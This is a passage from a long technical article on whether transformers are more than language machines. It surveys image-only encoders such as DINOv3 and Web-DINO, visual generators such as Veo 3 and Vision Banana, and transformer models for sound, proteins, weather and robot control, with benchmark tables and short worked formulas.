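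These scores also depend on human labels, because the decoders learned from boxes and outlines that people had drawn and named. The decoders are large too. The one for detection has 100 million weights, more than all of ViT-Base, and the one for segmentation has 927 million. Simpler tests show more about the encoder. The next table gives results for frozen networks with only a linear layer on top, except in the last column, where an algorithm separates an object from its background using just the similarities between patches. That test needs no labelled examples, and its score is the share of pictures in which the algorithm located an object correctly. SigLIP 2 and PEcore are recent successors to CLIP from Google and Meta.

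| Network | Learned from | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K, mIoU | Depth error, indoor scenes | Objects located without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | images | 87.3% | 49.5 | 0.372 | 60.4% |
| DINOv3 | images | 88.4% | 55.9 | 0.309 | 69.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | images and captions | 89.1% | 42.7 | 0.494 | 24.7% |
| PEcore | images and captions | 89.3% | 38.9 | 0.590 | 18.2% |

The 4-point gap of 2020 has shrunk to less than 1 point in naming the main object. The encoder was fine-tuned with labels in 2020, but here it is frozen. Training the ImageNet probe adjusts about 4 million weights using labels and leaves 6.7 billion unchanged, so the labels mostly attach names to distinctions the network already makes.

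The network trained without captions does much better than CLIP on any task that depends on where things are. Siméoni and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness to its focus on the picture as a whole. That makes sense, because a caption like "our dog at the beach" doesn't indicate which patches show the dog. Training on language seems to be a fairly poor way to learn outlines and distances.

### The same pictures, with and without captions

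DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 differ in their data, size and training, so the table can't isolate the effect of captions. Fan and colleagues, who include LeCun, designed a study to isolate it. They used 2 billion captioned pictures from the web to train ViTs with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 billion weights in two ways. The CLIP models learned from the pictures and their captions, while the Web-DINO models learned from the pictures alone with the DINOv2 method.

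They compared the networks by having them answer questions about images. To do this, they froze each encoder, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B through a small adapter, and trained the adapter and the language model on the same examples. The score is an average over 16 benchmarks:

| Encoder size | Web-DINO (images only) | CLIP (images and captions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 |
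| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 |

CLIP is clearly better at the smaller sizes but stops improving at around 3 billion weights, while Web-DINO improves at every step and overtakes it at 5 billion. The exact crossing point is uncertain because Web-DINO leads by only 0.3 points there, and CLIP's scores vary by more than that from one size to the next. Web-DINO's steady improvement is better evidence than either of its two wins.

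The two models also have different strengths that the average doesn't show. At 7 billion weights, Web-DINO scores 61.5 to CLIP's 55.4 on the four benchmarks that depend most on looking closely, with questions about things like position and depth, but CLIP leads by 35.3 to 31.4 on the four about charts, documents and other writing. Training Web-DINO for four times as long raised its score on charts and writing to 39.4 and its average to 55.2. SigLIP 2 still had a slightly higher average at the same resolution, 56.3, but it had processed 45 billion captioned examples, compared with Web-DINO's 8 billion pictures.

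The comparison shows that image-only training can preserve as much useful information about a picture as training with captions, at least for these questions and with Llama as the language model. The encoder stays frozen, and Llama gets a picture's details only through it. The study doesn't show that a network can learn to answer questions from pictures alone, because every score comes from a system in which Llama supplies the words and much of the general knowledge.

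More recent work makes the choice between training with captions and training on images alone look less important for assistants. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained all parts of their systems from scratch, using the same data sources and the same total amount of computing. Encoders pre-trained with captions and encoders pre-trained on images alone did about as well as one with no separate pre-training, as long as pre-training used no more than 15% of the computing. These encoders had only 0.4 billion weights, and Fan and colleagues' results suggest that captions should give an advantage at that size. The results probably differ because Brown and colleagues kept adjusting the encoders along with the language model. But that later training used captioned pictures, so their result doesn't show that a network can do without language.

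Training without captions isn't enough to make a network as good as DINOv3 at locating objects. When Siméoni and colleagues tested how well networks locate objects without labels, the largest Web-DINO scored 29.7%, close to SigLIP 2's 24.7% and far below DINOv3's 69.5%. The training method and the choice of pictures evidently matter as well.

### Next-token prediction with no words

The Large Vision Model of 2024 applied the idea behind image GPT on a much larger scale. In *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models*, Bai, Geng and colleagues used a separate network to turn each of 1.64 billion pictures and video frames into 256 codes from a list of 8,192, which gave 420 billion codes in total. They then trained a transformer on these codes, without any text, to predict the next one. The transformer had the same architecture as the language model LLaMA and up to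 3 billion weights.

The training data consisted of "visual sentences" of up to 16 pictures. One might be a series of video frames, and another might alternate photographs with maps of their outlines or depth. People can therefore specify a task without words. For example, they can show the model seven pairs of a photograph and its outline map, then an eighth photograph, and the model generates the eighth outline map.

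With this kind of prompt, the model scored 47.7 to 51.3 for separating an object from its background, compared with 24.3 to 30.4 for the best earlier model that took its instructions from example pictures. It also located 81.2% of the key points on objects, such as the corners of a chair, in a dataset it hadn't trained on, while a specialized system located 78.6%. Bai and colleagues say that specialized models still did better in general.

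There is little evidence of anything like reasoning. On ten puzzles from a non-verbal intelligence test, the model got three right, where guessing would get two. On 900 simpler artificial puzzles, it did very well when the pattern concerned size (94%, with 50% for guessing) but only a little better than chance for shape and colour. When the example pictures were meant to convey counting, it produced an apple in the shape of a pear. Bai and colleagues note that a few pictures often leave the task more ambiguous than a sentence would. Being able to state the task in words is a good practical reason to attach a language model to a vision network, but it doesn't mean that the vision network needs words to process pictures.

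### Did language choose the pictures?

Even when a network learns only from pictures, people often use text to choose them. Web-DINO, for example, learned from 2 billion pictures in a collection called MetaCLIP. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) explains that the selection starts from a list of search terms taken from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary of related word meanings. A program looks for these terms in the captions and then, as *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes, resamples the pictures so that common terms dominate less. Words therefore determined how many pictures of each kind Web-DINO got, although it never received a caption.

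The Large Vision Model has a similar history. Most of its pictures come from LAION-5B, the successor to *LAION-400M* (2021), which used CLIP to filter pairs of pictures and captions from the web. Some of the model's visual sentences consist of pictures from a single ImageNet class, so human categories directly shaped that part of the training.

The influence on the DINO models is less direct. About 79% of DINOv2's 142 million training pictures were ImageNet photographs or similar web pictures picked by a program. Siméoni and colleagues started with 17 billion public Instagram pictures, used DINOv2 to group them by appearance, and sampled evenly from the groups. They added pictures similar to those in chosen datasets, as well as ImageNet itself, which made up a tenth of the training batches. They used no labels, but people had collected ImageNet's photographs by searching for the names of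 its classes.

How much does this matter? Siméoni and colleagues also trained a network on the Instagram pictures without any of this selection. In a shortened training run, a linear probe on it scored 84.8% on ImageNet, compared with 87.2% for the full mixture. For identifying species of plants and animals the gap was much larger, at 70.1% against 87.0%. So choosing the pictures well helps a lot with fine distinctions, but a network can learn to tell most everyday objects apart without it. (People still decide what to photograph and post, and they tend to put the interesting thing in the middle. That is a human influence on the data, but it isn't text.)

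### Writing inside the pictures

Removing the captions doesn't remove every word, because photographs contain signs, labels, screens and T-shirts. Fan and colleagues suspected that Web-DINO had learned from these and tested the idea with the 2-billion-weight model. They used a small vision-language model to pick out pictures with writing in them, and kept the total number of training examples the same by repeating pictures:

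| Training pictures | Charts and writing | Average of all 16 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 2 billion | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| The 50.3% with readable text | 33.2 | 53.4 |
| The 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 40.4 | 53.7 |
| All 2 billion, with captions (CLIP) | 36.1 | 53.0 |

When trained on the right pictures, Web-DINO did better than CLIP even at reading, despite having no captions. Language still contributed partly to this result, because a language-trained model chose the pictures. The result also doesn't show that Web-DINO learned what any of the words mean, because the encoder only has to keep the letters distinguishable to help Llama read a chart.

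DINOv3 apparently goes further. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed 1,481 words and names, and some made-up words, on photographs that contained no other writing. They took the network's output for each photograph with a word on it, subtracted its output for the same photograph with a scrambled patch in place of the letters, and averaged the differences over 96 backgrounds to get one vector per word. Then they looked at which words had similar vectors.

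In DINOv3's two largest models, the ten words nearest to a country's name included its capital for 60% of countries. For example, "berlin" was near "germany". The figure was 55% for CLIP and almost zero for DINOv2, compared with 0.6% by chance. Brands from the same industry were also closer together than chance would predict, after controlling for similar spelling. In one of the two DINOv3 models, the vector for a printed word such as "tiger" pointed in a similar direction to the vectors for photographs of tigers. For more than half of the 200 class names tested, the nearest of ImageNet's 1,000 classes was the right one.

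This knowledge is patchy. In the better model, a synonym was among a word's ten nearest words only 10% of the time, compared with 69% to 74% for networks trained on text. Gjølbye and colleagues didn't test whole sentences. The 1-billion-weight Web-DINO showed no such effect, so even a large network trained on pictures with writing in them may not show it.

Nobody has established where DINOv3 got these associations. It may have learned them from what surrounds a word, such as the animal behind a sign at a zoo. Or it may have learned them from the text often laid over Instagram pictures, since "Berlin" and "Germany" must appear together in many of them. In that case, DINOv3 learned some word meanings much as a language model does, from words that occur together, except that its input was pixels.

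## What do transformers do with images and video beyond naming what is in them?

DINOv3 needed additional decoders to produce boxes and outlines, and most uses of transformers in vision follow this pattern. The attention and feed-forward layers stay much the same, and the last part of the network determines the kind of output.

### Boxes, outlines and distances

Object detectors output a set of labeled boxes. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a detector called DETR a few months before the vision transformer. A convolutional network processes the picture first, and a transformer then fills 100 slots at once, each with a box and a class or with "no object". During training, a program pairs every real object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairing with the lowest total error. If a photograph shows two dogs, two slots should describe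 them and the other 98 should output "no object", so the network learns not to report the same dog twice. On COCO, DETR scored 42.0 mAP, the same as a heavily tuned convolutional detector with about as many weights. It did better on large objects and worse on small ones. It also found all 24 giraffes in an artificial picture, although no training picture had more than 13.

Segmentation produces a mask, which marks whether each pixel belongs to an object. Meta's first Segment Anything Model (SAM), from 2023, outlined a single object that a user had clicked on or drawn a box around, and SAM 2 could follow such an object through a video. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outputs a mask for every matching object. In a video, it also gives each object an identity that stays the same from frame to frame. It has a decoder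 like DETR's and an extra token used to estimate the probability that the picture contains any matching object. On a new benchmark that measures both how well a model recognises whether a match is present and how well its masks fit, SAM 3 scored 54.1, about 74% of the estimated human score.

SAM 3 also works without words. If a user draws a box around one dog, the model finds all the dogs. On COCO pictures known to contain the object, it scored 76.8 with one example box and 58.8 with the name of the category. (The comparison favours the box, which already marks one of the objects to find.)

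Depth estimation gives a distance for every pixel. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything 3*, started from DINOv2, a ViT that had learned from images alone, and kept its architecture. For each photograph, their network outputs a depth map $D$ and a map of rays, which gives the camera's position $t$ and a direction $d$ for every pixel. The point in space that a pixel shows is then

$$P = t + D\,d$$

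If the camera is at (0, 0, 0), a direction of (0.2, −0.1, 1) and a depth of 3 give the point (0.6, −0.3, 3). When there are several photographs of a scene, some of the later layers pass information between patches from different photographs, so that the points fit together into one three-dimensional model. Depth Anything 3 neither takes in nor produces text at any stage, so it is a clear counterexample to the idea that the transformer is a language machine.

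### From noise to a picture

Transformers can also produce pictures. William Peebles and Saining Xie introduced the diffusion transformer, which generates images with much the same layers as a ViT, and many video generators now use this design. Its training task is to remove noise. A program takes a clean picture $x_0$ and a picture of pure random noise $x_1$ and blends them:

$$x_s = (1-s)\,x_0 + s\,x_1$$

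The network receives the blend $x_s$ and the noise level $s$, which lies between 0 and 1. Depending on the design, it estimates the noise $x_1$, the clean picture $x_0$ or the difference between them, $v = x_1 - x_0$. If we have any one of these, we can calculate the other two from it and the blend, as long as the blend contains both noise and picture. For instance, $x_0 = x_s - s\,v$. If a pixel's true value is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and $s$ is 0.5, then the blend is 0.2 and the difference is −1.2, so the formula gives 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8.

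Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, built small diffusion transformers that work directly on pixels, which makes the process easy to follow. Their models start from a given picture and generate a changed version of it:

1. A program fills a canvas of 192 by 192 pixels with random noise.
2. It cuts the canvas into 576 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, adds to each the matching patch of the given picture, and turns the result into embeddings.
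3. The embeddings pass through the transformer's layers, which also receive the noise level.
4. For each patch, the network outputs an estimate of the clean pixels.
5. The program moves the canvas a small step towards the estimate, lowers $s$ and returns to step 2, until no noise is left.

One step wouldn't be enough, because the best estimate from pure noise is a blurry average of many possible pictures. The model has less to guess as the picture takes shape.

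Larger generators usually add a separate network that first compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, so the transformer has fewer patches to process. They usually also add a text encoder, which turns the user's prompt into vectors that guide the removal of noise. For a video, the sequence contains patches from all the frames, and attention can connect any of them, so the model removes noise from the whole clip together.

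### What Veo 3 can do without training for it

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Google DeepMind's Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that has learned to generate convincing videos has also picked up more general visual skills. They gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and let it generate eight seconds of video. "Zero-shot" means that nobody had trained Veo 3 for the task. They treated the system as a black box, so the study is evidence about what a video generator can learn, not about a particular architecture.

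The researchers analysed 18,384 generated videos, covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they scored. For each of the 62, they generated 12 videos and counted the successes. The tasks included showing which objects float, rolling a burrito and taking objects out of a scene in a physically sensible order. They took even one success in 12 as a sign that the model has the ability, which is a generous standard, but they used "reliably" only for success rates close to 100%. The model failed at some tasks, such as planning how to get a sofa through a small door.

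The scored tasks give a clearer picture. These results allow ten attempts per picture:

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the edges in a photograph (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialist tool |
| Outlining one to three large objects (mean IoU) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, an image generator |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture | up to 93% | around chance for Veo 2 |
| Solving 5 by 5 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

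Specialist tools still did better than Veo 3 at detecting edges, and SAM 2 still did better at outlining objects. Some of Veo 3's edge maps lost points for including foliage and tyre profiles that the human annotators hadn't traced.

The maze result is the most striking, because Veo 2 came out only about half a year before Veo 3. But Veo 3 had ten attempts at each maze, and a model with a one in seven chance of solving a maze on each attempt would solve about 79% of them within ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, beat Veo 3 on small mazes typed out as characters, but fell behind on 9 by 9 mazes and generally did poorly when the maze was a picture.

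Veo 3 did badly on some of the more abstract puzzles. It was shown how one object changes and had to change another in the same way. It could copy a change of colour or size, but with reflections and rotations it did worse than random guessing, which suggests it was consistently applying a wrong rule.

### Where the solution comes from

The video generator may not have solved all these tasks itself. Google's interface passes each prompt through a language model that rewrites it, and Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions, such as those to Sudoku puzzles, probably come from that model. As a check, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the pictures for three key tasks (robot navigation, mazes and symmetry). It couldn't solve them reliably, so those answers probably didn't come from the rewriter. But the check doesn't cover the other tasks, and a rewriter can help without solving a puzzle,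 for instance by describing the legal moves.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a language model turns a vague request into scenes, shots or layouts for a separate generator. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) introduces a rewriter to take over the reasoning because video generators struggle with complex logic.

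Chu and colleagues tested how much generators depend on this help. They made picture cards with a printed question and an empty answer box. Some questions only required copying a word, while others asked for a sum or a fact. Each generator got the card with the same general instruction to complete the task. In a second test, a rewriter expanded the prompt, and in a third, the researchers had the answer deleted from the rewritten prompt and kept everything else:

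| Generator | Card only | With rewriter | Answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 (images) | 0% | 86.0% | 0% |
| FLUX.3-klein (images) | 0% | 83.4% | 0% |
| MiniMax-H3 (video) | 1.4% | 98.3% | 0% |
| OmniWeaving (video) | 0% | 24.0% | 0% |

On these cards, the language model worked out the answer and the generator only drew it. The first column alone doesn't show this, because the generators failed even at copying and may not have known what to do with a card. But when Chu and colleagues trained four image generators on each type of card, the generators learned to copy (80% to 93% correct) and still got at most 2% of sums and factual questions right, even on cards from their training. In Qwen-Image-2.1, the vectors that the text encoder passed to the generator often contained the answer. For 140 of 150 factual questions, the answer's first token was among the ten that those vectors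 made most likely, but the generator wrote none of the answers.

This is good evidence that current generators use language to handle questions posed in words, but it doesn't show that they have to. Chu and colleagues trained their small pixel transformers from scratch on pictures of problems and their solutions, without text tokens or a text encoder. A model with 130 million weights solved 78.6% of new word problems when it could write intermediate steps on the canvas, one frame at a time, and 1.2% when it had to draw the answer at once. On a task that combines a calculation with painting a region, it scored 98.1% with intermediate steps and 29.2% without them. The models learned to read and calculate from the look of the characters alone, but they didn't learn to reason without language, because the tasks were narrow and the training pictures were full of written language, including worked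 solutions.

A maze is a different kind of problem because its solution is a picture. In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied open video generators by converting the estimate of the clean video at each step into a viewable clip. In the early steps, several faint routes through a maze appeared at once, and all but one later faded. They found this or a similar kind of competition between candidates in 72% of 200 examples. It is hard to see why a generator would produce several routes if a language model had already supplied one. However, most of their illustrations come from a generator with extra training on visual puzzles, and the effect was much weaker in generators without it.

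Wiedemer and colleagues compared Veo 3's frames to the written steps of a language model and called the process "chain-of-frames". Wang and colleagues think this comparison is wrong, since each step of noise removal works on all the frames at once. When they replaced all frames with noise at a single step, the score on their tests fell from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing one frame with noise at every step did much less harm. The two disruptions are not equivalent, because a ruined frame still has intact neighbours, but that is also part of their point, since attention lets the network repair one frame from the others.

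### Later tests of video generators

Other researchers have found video generators less capable than the title of the Veo 3 study suggests. In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning, with six videos for each case. It could locate a conspicuous handbag or follow a simple path, but it nearly always failed on long routes with many branches and was inconsistent at folding flat shapes into solids. They judged video models "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, generating extra videos made maze solving 10% to 20% more reliable, with little further gain on hard mazes.

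Veo 3's successes with floating and falling objects suggest that it has learned something about physics, but not that it has a dependable model of the world. Some researchers describe video generators as world models, networks that can predict how a scene will develop, because they think continuing a video convincingly requires some knowledge of how things move. But *Thinking in Frames* (2026) lists mazes in which the moving piece crosses walls, vanishes or turns up somewhere else. Guo and colleagues point out that a model can produce smooth videos from surface patterns in its training data without learning any general principle.

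Newer generators do better, but not by enough to settle the question. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 27 tasks with realistic pictures, such as untying a knot. The score multiplies progress towards the goal by how well the video keeps to the rules, so a model can't score well by teleporting a piece to the exit or by leaving everything where it is. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0 out of 100, while MiniMax-H3 scored 44.4 and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. These scores partly reflect the choice of tasks, since the researchers kept a task only if at least one generator solved an easy example and at least one failed. They also found that the later steps of noise removal mostly refine the early guess and seldom correct a wrong one, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported some self-correction.

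### Answers in colour

Benchmarks need answers in an exact format, which general-purpose image generators don't reliably follow. To fix this, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, trained Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro a little further on its usual training data mixed with a small amount of data for vision tasks. The resulting model, Vision Banana, answers with pictures that a program can decode.

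For segmentation, the prompt assigns a colour to each category, such as pure yellow for "skateboard". The model paints a new version of the photograph in those colours, and a program then assigns each pixel to the category with the nearest colour. When the task is to separate objects of one kind, the number of objects isn't known in advance, so the model picks a different colour for each one.

Depth is harder to encode, because distances have no upper limit and colours do. With Gabeur and colleagues' settings, the formula for turning a distance of $d$ metres into a number between 0 and 1 simplifies to

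$$f(d) = 1 - \frac{1}{(1 + d/10)^2}$$

An object 1 metre away gets the number 0.17, one at 10 metres gets 0.75 and one at 100 metres gets 0.99, so nearby distances take up most of the scale. This is useful for robots that grasp objects. The number then becomes a colour on a fixed path from black to white through the other colours, and the program reverses both steps to recover the distance.

On Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes with 19 categories, Vision Banana scored 69.9 mIoU and SAM 3 scored 65.2. Gabeur and colleagues also call this zero-shot, but in a different sense from the Veo 3 study, because they had trained Vision Banana to segment images, just not on Cityscapes data. A specialist model trained on Cityscapes scored much higher, at 84.2.

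The usual measure of depth accuracy is the share of pixels for which the estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Vision Banana's average was slightly higher than Depth Anything 3's, but each model won on two of the four collections:

| Collection | Vision Banana | Depth Anything 3 |
|---|---|---|
| NYU (rooms) | 0.948 | 0.963 |
| ETH3D (indoor and outdoor scenes) | 0.935 | 0.917 |
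| DIODE (indoor part) | 0.917 | 0.838 |
| KITTI (driving) | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| Average | 0.929 | 0.918 |

Vision Banana's lead comes from DIODE. Without it, Depth Anything 3 would be ahead by 0.944 to 0.933. On nuScenes, another collection of driving scenes, Vision Banana scored 0.643, compared with 0.840 for the best specialist that hadn't trained on that collection. But Vision Banana had no information about the camera's lens, which Depth Anything 3 uses, and it learned depth only from computer-generated scenes.

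Gabeur and colleagues conclude that learning to generate images had already taught Nano Banana Pro most of what it needed, and that the extra training mainly taught it the format. The small amount of new data supports this, as does Vision Banana's ability to generate images about as well as the original. But they describe only the extra training, not Nano Banana Pro's underlying network, so the result isn't evidence for or against any particular architecture. Vision Banana is also much more expensive to run than a specialist tool.

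Language models helped with two of the other tests. In one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first checked whether the object was in the picture. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote indirect descriptions as plain ones before Vision Banana processed them, though SAM 3 had the same help and scored slightly lower (77.0 against 79.3). Language may also contribute less visibly, as Chu and colleagues cite Google's documentation that its Gemini image models, which include Nano Banana Pro, always produce text before they draw.

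### What the prompt contributes

Veo 3 and Vision Banana get their tasks in words, but those words don't always contain the information needed to complete the task. In the Cityscapes test, Vision Banana received the same prompt for every photograph, a list of 19 categories and their colours, including categories that weren't in the picture. That prompt couldn't indicate which pixels showed the road and which showed the pavement in a particular photograph. The model had to get that information from the image, even if it produced some text of its own along the way.

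The prompt does rely on language for the categories. To paint the skateboard yellow, a model must have learned from captions or labels which things people call skateboards. Estimating depth doesn't require this, and Depth Anything 3 takes no prompt because its one task is built into its output. People can also specify a task with a box, as in SAM 3, or with pairs of example pictures, as in the Large Vision Model.

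Words are still the most flexible way to choose among many tasks, but poor wording can hide what a model is able to do. When Wiedemer and colleagues asked Veo 3 to complete symmetrical patterns, its single-attempt success rate on random patterns was 64 percentage points higher with the best wording than with the worst. Veo 3 also outlined objects better when they asked for a green background instead of a white one (0.74 against 0.66), possibly because many videos use green screens.

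## Does the same architecture work on data that is neither text nor images?

Photographs and videos are both grids of pixels, so success with them might mean only that the transformer suits two kinds of data. Researchers have since tried it on many others, and most of the resulting systems follow the same recipe as a ViT:

1. Cut the data into pieces and turn each piece into an embedding.
2. Add information about where each piece belongs in space, in time or in a sequence.
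3. Pass the embeddings through layers of attention and feed-forward networks.
4. Attach an output that suits the task, such as class scores, coordinates or movements.

The layers in step 3 usually change least. When designers do adjust them, they often add a number to the match between two tokens:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}} + b_{ij}$$

The first term is the usual match between a query and a key, and $b_{ij}$ depends on how the two pieces of data are related, for instance how far apart they are. If $b_{ij}$ is strongly negative for distant pairs, attention becomes local, much like a convolution. Designers can therefore restore an inductive bias wherever they know something useful about the data.

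### Sound and proteins

Sound needs few changes, because a program can turn a recording into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, pitch along the other, and brightness showing loudness. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2021, measures 128 frequency bands every hundredth of a second and cuts the result into overlapping patches of 16 by 16 values. Ten seconds of sound becomes about 1,200 tokens. The rest is a ViT with one output for each of the 527 kinds of sound in AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips. It scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.459 when training started from a ViT trained on ImageNet photographs, but only 0.366 when it started from random weights. BEATs, a later family of Microsoft models trained partly by filling in hidden patches of sound, reached 0.506 when several models combined their outputs.

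Moving an ear up a photograph doesn't change what it is, though, while moving a bark up a spectrogram raises its pitch. Speech systems also often keep some convolution. OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes recordings, has two convolutional layers before its transformer.

Proteins required much more specialised design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2021) predicts the shape from the chain. It aligns the chain with related chains from other species in a table with one row per chain and one column per position, and each cell is a token. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together in evolution, so comparing the chains gives evidence about the shape. Attention runs along the rows and columns separately. A second table has a vector for every pair of positions and supplies the $b_{ij}$ for attention along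 the rows. The network updates this second table three positions at a time, since the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C.

AlphaFold 2 outputs the position and orientation of every amino acid in three dimensions. In a 2020 contest on structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also handles DNA and small molecules such as drugs. It uses one token per amino acid or DNA unit and one per atom for most other molecules, and it produces the coordinates by removing noise, as image generators do.

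AlphaFold learned nothing from human language, and its output is a shape. Biologists write proteins as strings of letters, which a defender of the language-machine idea could call a kind of text, but the letters only name chemical units.

### Weather and robots

Microsoft's Aurora (2025) is a weather forecasting model with 1.3 billion weights. Its input is the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart, including temperature, wind and humidity at the surface and at several altitudes. A token covers a block of grid points at one level, and its embedding includes its latitude, longitude and altitude. The model predicts the same variables six hours later, and repeatedly feeding its output back in extends the forecast to ten days.

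On a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, the weather model Aurora turns blocks of 4 by 4 points into tokens, which gives 64,800 tokens per level. It processes four levels at once, so full attention would need about 67 billion scores per head. Aurora instead restricts attention to windows, as the Swin Transformer does for photographs. After further training on a finer grid, its ten-day forecasts were more accurate than the leading physics-based model's on 92% of targets. A target is a combination such as wind speed at one altitude three days ahead.

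Physics-based models and other kinds of neural network are still useful. Aurora's training data came largely from physics-based models, and its forecasts start from an estimate of current conditions that weather centres produce with such models. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) is a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points on a mesh around the globe. It beat the same physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 targets, on a coarser grid. The two percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs, but evidently a good forecaster doesn't have to be a transformer.

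Models that control robots usually start as vision-language models trained on pictures and text from the web. Further training on recordings of robots at work turns them into vision-language-action models. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) takes image patches and the words of an instruction as input tokens, and outputs a short series of numbers for how far to move and turn the gripper, how far to open it and whether to stop. Each movement has 256 possible levels, and RT-2 outputs the level as a token from the language model's vocabulary. With unfamiliar objects and surroundings it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which hadn't started from a vision-language model.

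RT-2 comes closer to fitting the claim that AI only manipulates text than the other three systems do. It outputs text tokens, and what it learned from language helps it follow instructions about objects that no robot in its training had handled. But the tokens are only a convenient code for movements. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, dropped that code in its π0 model (2024), which keeps the vision-language model but generates the next 50 movements as continuous numbers by removing noise. Ordinary control software still turns such movements into motor commands.

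### One design for any input

All four systems needed someone to decide how to cut up the data. *Perceiver* (Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues, 2021) describes a single architecture meant to accept almost any kind of data. The network has a fixed set of learned vectors, 512 in the version for photographs. These vectors supply the queries, and the input supplies the keys and values, so the input elements never attend to one another. An input of 50,176 pixels requires about 26 million attention scores per head, roughly a hundredth of what full attention would need. Ordinary attention then runs among the 512 vectors, and the network returns to the input several times to collect more information.

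Perceiver performed about as well on ImageNet as ResNet-50 and a ViT when given single pixels as input. It was also competitive on sound, video and point clouds, which are sets of points in space like those a laser scanner produces. The original Perceiver could only produce simple outputs such as class labels. The survey *Vision Generalist Model* (2025) describes how a successor, Perceiver IO, extended the idea to many kinds of output.

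Perceiver still relied on some knowledge about the data, because each pixel came with its coordinates. It didn't replace specialised designs, but it has become a useful component in some of them. Aurora, for example, uses the same mechanism to compress its many altitude levels into a few.

The transformer architecture is very flexible, but much simpler methods have beaten it on some data. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024), a paper on forecasting things like electricity use and road traffic, cites DLinear, a very simple model that outperformed the best transformers of its time.

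### Reusing layers that learned from text

The trained weights, as well as the architecture, may work on different kinds of data. If so, layers trained only on text could process images without being changed.

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested this with GPT-2 in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. They froze its attention and feed-forward layers and trained only a new input layer, a new output layer, the position embeddings and the scaling numbers in layer normalization. For small images, the trained parts made up about 0.09% of the weights. Only attention can move information between patches in this design, so the trained parts couldn't do it.

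They also tried other frozen layers in the same set-up. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, first in 4 by 4 patches and then as a row of 1,024 grey pixels, and on a test that sorts protein sequences into 1,195 kinds of fold:

| What the frozen layers had learned from | CIFAR-10, patches | CIFAR-10, grey pixels | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (GPT-2) | 68.2% | 38.6% | 12.7% |
| Labelled photographs (a ViT) | 72.5% | 43.0% | 7.5% |
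| A memory game with strings of bits | 62.6% | 36.7% | 7.8% |
| Nothing (random weights) | 61.7% | 36.1% | 9.3% |
| Nothing, but with GPT-2's mean and spread of weights in each layer | 56.5% | 33.1% | 11.0% |

Training on text helped on all three tests and, judging by the last row, not just because GPT-2's weights have a convenient size. Lu and colleagues suggest that text may have prepared the model for proteins better than photographs did because protein sequences are also made of discrete units with a sort of grammar.

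But on images, random layers reached most of the accuracy of pretrained ones, so much of that accuracy clearly came from the small parts that were trained. With GPT-2's layers frozen, training only the output layer gave 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Also training the normalization parameters raised this to 54%, adding the input layer raised it to 60%, and adding the position embeddings raised it to 68%.

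Lu and colleagues' boldest finding was that the frozen model matched transformers trained entirely on the new task. On CIFAR-10 this came from comparing a frozen 36-layer model (72.1%) with a fully trained 3-layer one (70.3%), because the 12-layer version was hard to train. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, found out why. Lu and colleagues had used a single learning rate for nearly all their tasks, and it was just below the point at which training the full 12-layer model breaks down. When Rothermel and colleagues tried a wide range of learning rates and chose the best for each set-up, the result reversed:

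| Test | Frozen, random weights | Frozen, text-trained | All trained, random start | All trained, text-trained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patches | 61.8% | 66.3% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
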